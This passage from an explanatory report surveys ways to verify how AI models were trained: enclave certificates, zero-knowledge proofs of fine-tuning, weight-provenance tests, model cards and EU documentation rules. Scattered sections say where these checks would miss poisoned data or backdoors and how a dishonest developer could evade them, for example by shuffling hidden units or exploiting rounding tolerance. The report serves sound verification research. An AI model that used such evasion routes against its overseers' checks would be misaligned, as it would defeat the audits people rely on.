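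When the machine starts, it records digests of its firmware, startup program and important system files in the TPM's registers. AICert then adds digests of the input data and the training procedure, such as a configuration file for the fine-tuning tool Axolotl. It fine-tunes the model on an ordinary graphics processor and adds a digest of the resulting weights. The TPM signs the registers, and this signed record is the model's certificate. If an engineer had run the job with a lower learning rate than the one in the stated configuration file, the register would hold a different value and the certificate would not match that file.

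A TPM records which software started, but it doesn't encrypt memory or stop an administrator from interfering with a running job. Aguirre and Millet named Microsoft Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step. Their 2024 prototype worked only for fine-tuning on Azure with data that anyone could download. It did not yet help developers with secret data, and it had not had an outside audit.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor. They also say the project has not yet addressed poisoned data, which undercuts that claim. The certificate identifies the data, but it would still be valid if someone had planted poisoned documents in that data beforehand.

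### What the signed report leaves out

The measurement covers the software the machine loads at launch. A configuration file, checkpoint or patch that arrives later is missing from the report unless the measured program hashes it. Tinfoil's Modelwrap fills this gap for finished weights, and Atlas fills it for the inputs and settings of a training job.

A program that accepts outside commands leaves a larger gap. Suppose the Larch-1B training program has a remote login for emergencies, and at step 40,000 an engineer uses it to cut the learning rate. The measurement stays the same, because the login was part of the original program. The program would therefore have to refuse logins and accept changes only through a queue inside the enclave that records every request, much like the journal in *Interactive Training 2*.

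The verifier has to trust the makers of both the main processor and the graphics processors, because anyone with the makers' signing keys could forge a report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements, since a government may not want to depend on another country's chip company.

Physical access also matters, especially if the developer owns the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) criticizes Nvidia's H100 for encrypting neither its memory nor its direct links to other graphics processors. The B100 generation encrypts both. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, treat the memory as safe because it sits inside the processor's sealed package. That may be reasonable for a rented machine, but a developer that owns its machines and has months to work on them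 is harder to defend against. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of secure enclaves, often with physical access or by observing side effects such as timing.

### Speed on one machine and on many

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, trained models on one server with eight B200s, with confidential mode on and off.

| Model and number format | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Extra time |
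|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed, and the extra time comes from encrypting the data that the processors send each other. The study assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure the time needed for startup and signed reports.

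Lee and colleagues had found much larger slowdowns. On four processors, confidential training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. The processors pass gradients around a ring, and at every hop the sender encrypts the message and the receiver decrypts and checks it, so adding processors adds more of this work. When Lee and colleagues grouped the gradients into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown for GPT-2 fell to 3.03 times. The two studies used different models and methods of dividing the work, so the smaller slowdown in the later study can't be attributed to newer hardware alone.

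Large training runs use many machines, which these figures don't cover. A graphics processor normally exchanges data directly with its machine's network card. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path between a graphics processor and the main processor at about 10 gigabytes per second. The gradients of a one-billion-parameter model take up 2 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so moving them once over that path would take 0.2 seconds, about a tenth of the duration of a Larch-1B step. A new standard for connecting devices to enclaves could allow the direct exchange in confidential mode, but it depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for their system.

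Confidential mode may also complicate replay. It restricts the timers that tuning software uses to choose kernels and blocks one method of combining results across processors. A run in confidential mode could therefore use different kernels than an ordinary run on the same machine, and round differently.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need to trust the developer's hardware. For Larch-1B, the developer would publish digests of the starting weights, the dataset, the configuration and the final weights. It would then prove that it has files matching these digests, and that training the starting weights on this dataset with this configuration produces the final weights. The developer can always produce a valid proof if this claim is true, with only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false. The verifier learns nothing about the files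 except that the claim is true.

Allen and colleagues warn that people in cryptocurrency often use "ZK" for any short proof of a computation, even one that hides nothing. A developer with secrets to protect needs to know whether a product's proofs hide them.

Checking a proof takes far less computing than the original work. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a training step, shows how this is possible. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a list of random numbers, r, and checks whether

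A(Br) = Cr

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 10), then Br is (65, 87), and both sides of the equation equal (239, 543). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the right side would be (239, 553) and the check would fail.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but this check takes only three million. It also detects a single false entry anywhere in C with near certainty, which checking a random sample of entries can't do. Proof systems for training apply related checks to committed values, so the verifier never sees the matrices. For functions that aren't simple sums and products, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

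A proof of the full training run covers every step, so it would catch ten steps of training on undeclared text. Replaying 1 percent of the steps would miss them at least 90 percent of the time. The proof would still not detect poisoned documents in the committed dataset.

### From small models to 13 billion parameters

The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. VeriML (2021) proved only a random sample of training steps, and only for simple models. A 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues handled logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The same year, Sun and Zhang's zkDL handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen (2024) combines the proofs of successive steps into one short proof, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for the image network VGG-11.

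*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system now called VeriLoRA, extended zero-knowledge proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The system keeps the work manageable by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof must still cover the calculation through the whole model.

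For OPT-13B, a smaller relative of OPT-175B, one training step on a single text example took 249 seconds to prove on an Nvidia A100, plus 554 seconds to compute the commitments. Verification took less than four seconds. At that rate, a fine-tuning job that handled 10,000 examples one at a time would need about 93 days on one processor to compute the commitments and proofs, though several processors could probably prove different steps in parallel.

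*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also uses LoRA, and ties the proof to the origin of the data. Before training, the developer commits to a manifest of the settings and to every example, along with its source, license and preprocessing. The proof then shows that every batch came from the committed data, that the optimizer followed the manifest, and that the job respected any quotas, such as a 5 percent limit on medical texts. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate or one of Adam's constants during a run, the proof failed immediately. An undisclosed edit like the one at step 40,000 of Larch-1B's training would make the proof fail in the same way.

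Proving a step took 16.8 seconds with rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under a fifth of a second. Proving time depends heavily on the model and the length of the text, so these figures aren't directly comparable with VeriLoRA's. The quotas rely on the developer's labels, so a medical text labeled as general would not count toward the 5 percent.

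Liang and colleagues consider a proof of full training too computationally demanding for language models, so they prove a finished model's loss on test texts instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the texts, and so can't tune the weights to suit them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts without revealing the weights. For the operations that Liang and colleagues measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method could support a score on a model card, but would not show how the developer trained the model. It would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor included the trigger in the test texts.

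### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer has to scale up every fraction and round it. With 14 binary digits after the point, the default in Akgül and colleagues' system, 0.1 becomes 1,638/16,384, or about 0.09998. After this rounding, addition is exact, so its order doesn't matter.

Graphics processors normally train in floating point, where the order of operations affects the result, so the proof verifies a slightly different computation from the one the processors ran. As with reruns on different hardware, the two computations can produce very different weights.

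The developer could train with the proof system's arithmetic, or the proof could allow any result within a tolerance. Akgül and colleagues use proof-friendly approximations and accept small deviations in each update. The approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. The tolerance may be a bigger problem, because a dishonest trainer could exploit it at every step.

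Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead propose to prove the floating-point computation itself, including the rounding. They would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and use whole-number equations to check that the processor rounded correctly. Checking one multiplication and addition would take about 90 equations.

But the shortcut for matrix multiplication doesn't work when the proof must cover the rounded results. A(Br) and Cr add the same numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding can make them differ even when the processor computed C correctly. The proposal therefore checks randomly chosen entries of C one at a time, and can miss changes that affect only a few entries.

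### A design for large training runs

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how this could work for pre-training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though they have not built the system.

1. Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step, including the architecture, the optimizer and the order of additions. It publishes digests of the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays secret.
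2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the specification.
3. During the run, the graphics processors compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a linked chain.
4. Devices that the auditor has installed on the cables between machines hash the messages passing through them. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of digests for a run that never took place.
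5. Once the digests are fixed, the auditor names a step, a layer and some entries to check. The developer reloads the weights, repeats the calculation, and proves that the chosen values match the published roots, the specification and, where relevant, the messages on the cables.

By default, the auditor would check 4,605 random entries of a matrix. If 1 percent of the entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 100,000 were false, the same sample would include a false entry less than 5 percent of the time.

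Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's extra work would add 2 to 10 percent to the training budget, mostly for deterministic arithmetic and the rest for hashing. They measured the overhead of determinism on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the rest of the estimate depends on software that doesn't exist yet. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. That would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, several hundred larger checks, and proofs of ten complete steps out of 100,000.

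An earlier estimate, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), put the overhead at roughly 500,000 times the cost of training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The estimate for the new design is lower mostly because the design proves less. Proving one complete step would cost about $14,000, even though the proof checks only a sample of the entries in each matrix. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The estimate falls to a few percent of that budget only because the auditor leaves nearly all the steps unproved.

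Sampling is a good way for a government to enforce a limit on computing power. A developer that trained for more steps than it declared would send extra messages over the cables, and one that secretly used a wider model would have weights that don't fit the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such a check would cost $15,000 to $25,000. If a developer used 10 percent more data than it declared, 49 random checks of the training inputs would have a 99 percent chance of exposing this.

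By the same formula, finding ten steps of undeclared text in a run of 100,000 would take about 46,000 input checks. Checks of other operations wouldn't help much, because the processors would have handled the undeclared text correctly. So this design would be much less useful to a buyer who fears a backdoor than to a government that counts operations.

The authors expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if researchers make progress on several of 13 open problems at once. They rate one problem as the riskiest because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, for a full language model in native floating point. They plan to try this first on a model with one million parameters, and would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle there.

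A run of this size would also suffer an estimated 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors. An auditor could mistake these for cheating, and a dishonest developer could use them to hide it. The devices on the cables also can't monitor traffic between graphics processors in the same machine.

The first version would cover only single-site pre-training of dense models. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, so it could not have verified the full training of K2-Horizon's largest model.

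## Testing the weights themselves for their origin

Replays, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs all need the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can still compare the released weights with those of other models. Training doesn't erase every trace of a model's starting weights, so a model built on another one usually resembles it more than chance can explain. Tests for such traces can expose a developer who claims to have trained a model from scratch but started from someone else's. They reveal much less about the later training.

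### Separate random starts

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began with separate random weights. The tester needs both models' weights, but no training data or records. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent.

Each layer of a language model computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, in an arbitrary order. Swapping units 3 and 8, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's answers. So unit 3 in one model should resemble unit 3 in a separately started model no more than it resembles any other unit there. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 3 is still recognizably the same unit, and the test uses this difference.

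1. For one layer, the software measures how similar each unit in the first model is to each unit in the second.
2. It pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering, and computes a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the null hypothesis were true.
4. It repeats this for every layer and combines the p-values.

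Suppose a layer has only ten units, and each one pairs with the same-numbered unit in the other model. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten units, all equally likely for separately started models, so the p-value is about 0.0000003. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-values for related models can be far smaller.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models that share the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2.

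| Model compared with Llama 2 | Built on Llama 2? | p-value | Difference in predictions (log scale, higher means more different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.16 | −10.40 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |
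| Orca 2 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.34 |

Llemma's result is notable because its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. A tester shouldn't rely on similar answers because, as the last column shows, Code Llama's predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models do.

P-values for unrelated models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tester using the common threshold of 0.05 would wrongly link about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs. The p-values for related models are so small that the tester can use a much stricter threshold and still identify the related pairs.

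A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which wouldn't change the model's answers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many language models, two weight matrices feed each hidden unit, and anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both matrices in the same way. The second version matches the two models' units once using each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results aren't guaranteed to be exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs of models, and it still detected every related pair.

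This version also works on models of different sizes. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

### The same pipeline with a different seed

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset with the same method, but with different starting weights and data orders. The tests correctly classified the two as independent. Two models can therefore come from the same code, configuration and dataset and still show no link, so an outsider can't check a developer's stated recipe by rerunning it with a new seed and comparing the weights with an independence test.

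A shared seed causes the opposite problem. Two companies that use the same public training code, architecture, type of processor and seed could start from identical weights by coincidence. A tiny p-value would then look like proof of copying, though it shows only that the models have a common origin. The test also can't tell whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

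### Traces of the order of training data

The memorization test for checkpoints relies on models remembering recent training text best. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that a finished model also retains traces of the order of its training text. They compare the model to a palimpsest, a parchment on which old writing remains faintly visible under the new.

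Their null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the random order in which another model saw its training data. The tester needs that order, but not the suspect model's weights. It's enough to query the suspect model for the probabilities it assigns to pieces of the training text. The tester then computes

ρ = correlation between log(P(x) / P₀(x)) and t(x)

where P(x) is the suspect model's probability for text x, P₀(x) is an unrelated model's probability for the same text, and t(x) is the text's position in the training order. Dividing by P₀ corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. The correlation uses ranks instead of the raw values.

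Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from the open models Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models whose fine-tuning had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The tests used 100,000 query tokens for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. More training weakens the traces. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

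If the tester has only text that the suspect model wrote, the simplest method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another method needs a few hundred, but the tester must retrain the last part of the original model several times with the data in different orders.

The suspect model's developer doesn't have to cooperate, but the test requires the developer of the possible ancestor to have disclosed at least part of the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company with secret data could disclose the order of just its Wikipedia articles.

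### A p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰

According to its documentation, the research model Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was actually trained on the version with duplicates.

Such an extreme p-value can come from a very weak correlation. Suppose the tester uses a million pieces of text and finds a correlation of 0.0164. If the model had nothing to do with that training order, the correlation would typically differ from zero by about

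1 / √1,000,000 = 0.001

The observed correlation is 16.4 times the typical difference due to chance, and a correlation at least this large would occur by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. With only 10,000 pieces of text, the typical difference would be 0.01, and the same correlation would occur by chance about once in 20 tries (a p-value of about 0.05).

The result is evidence that these weights came from a run on the version with duplicates, in a particular order. It doesn't show why the documentation is wrong. Someone could have pointed the training job at the wrong folder or uploaded the wrong checkpoint, and a mistake seems more likely than deception for a model meant for research.

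The p-value also doesn't show whether the rest of the pipeline matched its description. The order of the data could still have left a clear trace if an engineer had halved the learning rate partway through or run code that was never saved. Adding 250 poisoned documents would hardly have changed the model's ranking of a million other texts. Liu and Sharma likewise object to tests of this kind because traces of the declared data don't rule out undeclared data.

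### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit is a simpler tool for companies that download models. It gives two models a similarity score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. The score isn't a p-value, and the kit doesn't test a formal null hypothesis. The user needs either both models' weights, or one model's weights and Cisco's database of fingerprints for about 150 base models.

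The kit first compares the models' architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines five measurements of the weights:

- how the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) relate to one another
- how large the embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each token was in training
- the weights of the normalization layers, small layers that rescale values and change little in fine-tuning
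- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely individual weights match in a sample of layers

The kit also compares tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but the result doesn't affect the score. Unrelated models often share a tokenizer, as StableLM and Pythia do.

Cisco tested its toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. It classified 96.4 percent correctly, with a precision of 98.1 percent and a recall of 94.6 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). These rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes explain the missed pairs better than the false match.

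One false match in 56 is a low rate for a single comparison, but at that rate, a company that compared an unrelated model with all 150 models in the database would get two or three false matches. The benchmark included deliberately difficult pairs, so the real number may be lower.

The first stage also has a weakness, because models trained separately can share an architecture. Cisco writes that two models with identical architecture specifications can be confidently classified as related, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues trained two OLMo models with the same architecture from separate starts. A user should therefore look at the score from the weights even when the specifications match.

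### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei's model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights vary within each layer, then compares models by how this variation changes from layer to layer. Writing for the news site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns of Huawei's Pangu and Qwen. HonestAGI also pointed out that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team.

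Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend processors. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. The dispute was still unresolved in that week's press reports.

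The evidence is suggestive but much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ implies. A correlation of 0.927 is good evidence of shared origin only if unrelated models rarely reach it, and the paper's comparison set can't show this well. Of the 14 models it lists, nine are from the Qwen family, three are Llama-based, one is OLMoE and one is Pangu. Models trained with similar methods may also develop similar patterns across their layers without sharing any weights.

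The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused code, which it admits, but anyone can train new weights with borrowed code. The second test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues would be more informative because it compares individual hidden units and can handle models of different shapes. Huawei released the weights, so outsiders could run this test without the company's permission.

### Learning from another model's answers

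In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. The new model can start from its own random weights, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately count such a model as independent. Most of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning examples came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, but those examples alone should not cause an independence test to link K2-Horizon to either model.

Some distilled models also inherit weights. The test linked DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³, probably because the smaller model started from parts of the larger one. The training-order results don't show how well that method would detect distillation, because all 41 models started from the ancestor's weights.

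Comparing models' behavior may help. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Qwen weights. They used Cisco's kit to compare weights and a method from the company VAIL to compare behavior. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalog and counted how many were from the Qwen family.

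| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Models built on Nvidia's own weights resembled Qwen in behavior but not in weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues caution that the different catalogs and methods could also explain it. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and they require other evidence, such as documentation of the parent model, before calling two models related.

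A dispute from July 2026 was even harder to settle from weights. A senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy Anthropic's leading model in Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026). Researchers responded that evidence was lacking, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, so outsiders couldn't compare them with Kimi K3's. Even if they could, finding that the models had separate random starts would not rule out distillation. Anthropic's records of who had queried its model, and how often, would probably be more useful.

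### Recovering the seed and the processor

A more recent method recovers part of the training pipeline from the weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (DePue, November 2026) looks for traces of a model's random starting weights. The same seed can give different starting weights on chips with different numbers of cores. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that best reproduced the traces.

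The method's results agreed with the disclosures for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It also matched six recent models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US license for export to China. DePue estimates that the best chance match in a search this large would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

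The match identifies the type of chip that generated the starting weights. DePue infers that the companies probably trained the models on the same type of chip, but acknowledges that the method doesn't prove this. The method also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. Specially configured AMD hardware could produce the same pattern, although DePue ruled this out for one model and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

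### Testing Larch-1B without its developer

The signed statement for Larch-1B, an invented model, lists random starting weights, seed 1234 and eight H100 processors. An outsider could use the published code and that seed to generate starting weights on an H100, then look for traces of them in the released model. A strong match would support the stated seed and random start, and would be consistent with the stated processor type. Without a match, the statement could be false, or training could have erased the traces.

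The outsider could also compare Larch-1B with every public model of similar size. If the developer had secretly started from OLMo 2 1B, an independence test would probably refute the claim of random starting weights. A p-value of 0.4 would mean only that the test had found no link to OLMo. The developer could still have started from a private model that no outsider can examine. If the outsider used only the basic test, the developer could also have started from OLMo and concealed the link by shuffling the hidden units.

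None of these tests would reveal that an engineer had cut the learning rate at step 40,000. They would also miss a few poisoned documents, because Larch-1B would have the same starting weights with or without those documents.

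## What model cards and laws ask developers to state about training

An outsider who tests Larch-1B's weights can check only a few of the developer's statements about its training. For the rest, readers depend on what the developer chose to disclose or was legally required to disclose. Neither kind of disclosure usually gives enough detail to identify a training pipeline.

### What the model card was for

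*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards, one- or two-page records that developers would publish with each trained model. The researchers were responding to failures such as face-detection software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, which were discovered only after companies had deployed the software. Their card therefore focuses on test results for different groups of people.

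Only a small part of the model card's nine sections concerns training. One line covers "training algorithms, parameters, fairness constraints or other applied approaches". Training data has its own section, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case a developer can give only the broad make-up of the data. They also wrote that the card does not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques.

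These choices were sensible for helping a hospital or an employer decide whether a model suits its needs, because that depends more on test results than on the learning rate. But a card written this way is poor evidence of how a developer made a particular model file.

### Three releases compared

Leading companies now publish much longer documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, has 120 pages, mostly on safety tests. The table compares the card's account of training with those for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, and K2-Horizon. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

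| | Claude 4 (closed) | DeepSeek-V3 (open weights) | K2-Horizon (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | None | Code for running the model, not for training it | 17 repositories, covering every stage |
| Configuration | Names of some training methods | Main settings, including the planned learning rates | Settings, plus logs of 58 training runs |
| Data | Broad categories and a cutoff of March 2025 | 14.8 trillion tokens, without a list of sources | 21.6 terabytes of data, plus programs to regenerate the later data |
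| Compute | None | 2.788 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H800 | Running times for nearly every stage |
| Interventions | None | A statement that there were no rollbacks | Counts and causes of rollbacks |
| Digest of the weights | None, since the weights are secret | On the download site | On the download site |

DeepSeek's statement about rollbacks is unusually specific, and a verifier could test it against the training logs. DeepSeek published neither the logs nor the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders cannot verify the statement.

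Even the K2-Horizon release has gaps. *K2-Horizon* reports that two later training stages of the smaller models have no logged duration, and that the team received one of those stages only as a finished checkpoint. A note also explains that the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models' scores on two tests come from later checkpoints, made to fix the models' tendency to repeat themselves. Without that note, a reader could have attributed those scores to the wrong weights.

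The digests in the last row come from Hugging Face, which computes one for each large file at upload. They identify the files but not the training that produced them.

### How complete the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent survey, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

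Part of the fall reflects a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, the researchers set stricter criteria for several questions and added companies that had never taken part. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation used for its model, 6 × 10²³ operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

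Companies that release their models' weights tend to disclose more than those that don't, but the open companies differ widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The closed developers Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged roughly 40.

Several of the index's questions cover whether a company discloses parts of its training pipeline, by listing every training stage, naming the models it built on, releasing training code, and describing its data well enough for others to replicate them. None of the 100 questions covers changes made during a run or a digest of the weights, so a company could score 100 without mentioning an edit like the one at step 40,000. Wan and colleagues also score whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true.

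Newer studies of individual cards find similar gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) rated cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as where data came from and who labeled them. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to 2.70 for StarCoder, built by the open research project BigCode. Scores within a model family never differed by more than 0.65 points, so disclosure seems to depend mainly on the developer's habits.

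*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated component lists for models on Hugging Face and found the largest gaps in the fields that draw on model cards. Of the models that cited a research paper, 65 percent included dataset information, compared with 35 percent of the others. Few of the lists linked a model to its source code.

Not everyone thinks cards should say more about training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites studies in which cards already focused on model details, training data and intended use, and neglected limitations and evaluation. A company that deploys a model may well need information about limitations and evaluation more than further detail about training. The commercial reward for writing a good card also seems limited, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024)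 analyzed 32,000 cards and found that they had only a moderate effect on downloads.

### The European Union's documentation duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers to state more about training than the American laws discussed below do. Under Article 53, which Better Regulation reproduces, the provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation that covers the training process, keep it up to date, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, though the public has no right to read it.

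Annex XI of the text that the European Union (2024) adopted requires providers to describe the design of the training process, the methods used, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also describe the data, the computing power and the training time. Providers have some discretion over how much they write, because they must provide this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). Companies that build products on the model get a shorter account, which covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated them, but not the design of the training process, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex XII.

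In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories commit to documentation that meets these duties. The code's standard form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key decisions. Its example of a good answer mentions random starting weights, the Adam optimizer and two training stages. That explains the approach but gives far too little detail to repeat a run.

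The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash of the files, "where available". This is the closest any of these rules comes to tying an account of training to particular weights. Signatories keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after releasing the model and protect them against accidental changes. They don't have to keep the checkpoints or logs that would show whether the form was accurate.

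The Act exempts many open models from these documentation duties. A model qualifies if it is released under a free and open-source license, with public weights and basic information on architecture and use, unless it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. K2-Horizon's largest model used about a fifth of that number and has an open license, so its developers would probably not have to give the EU technical documentation, although they published more than the form requires.

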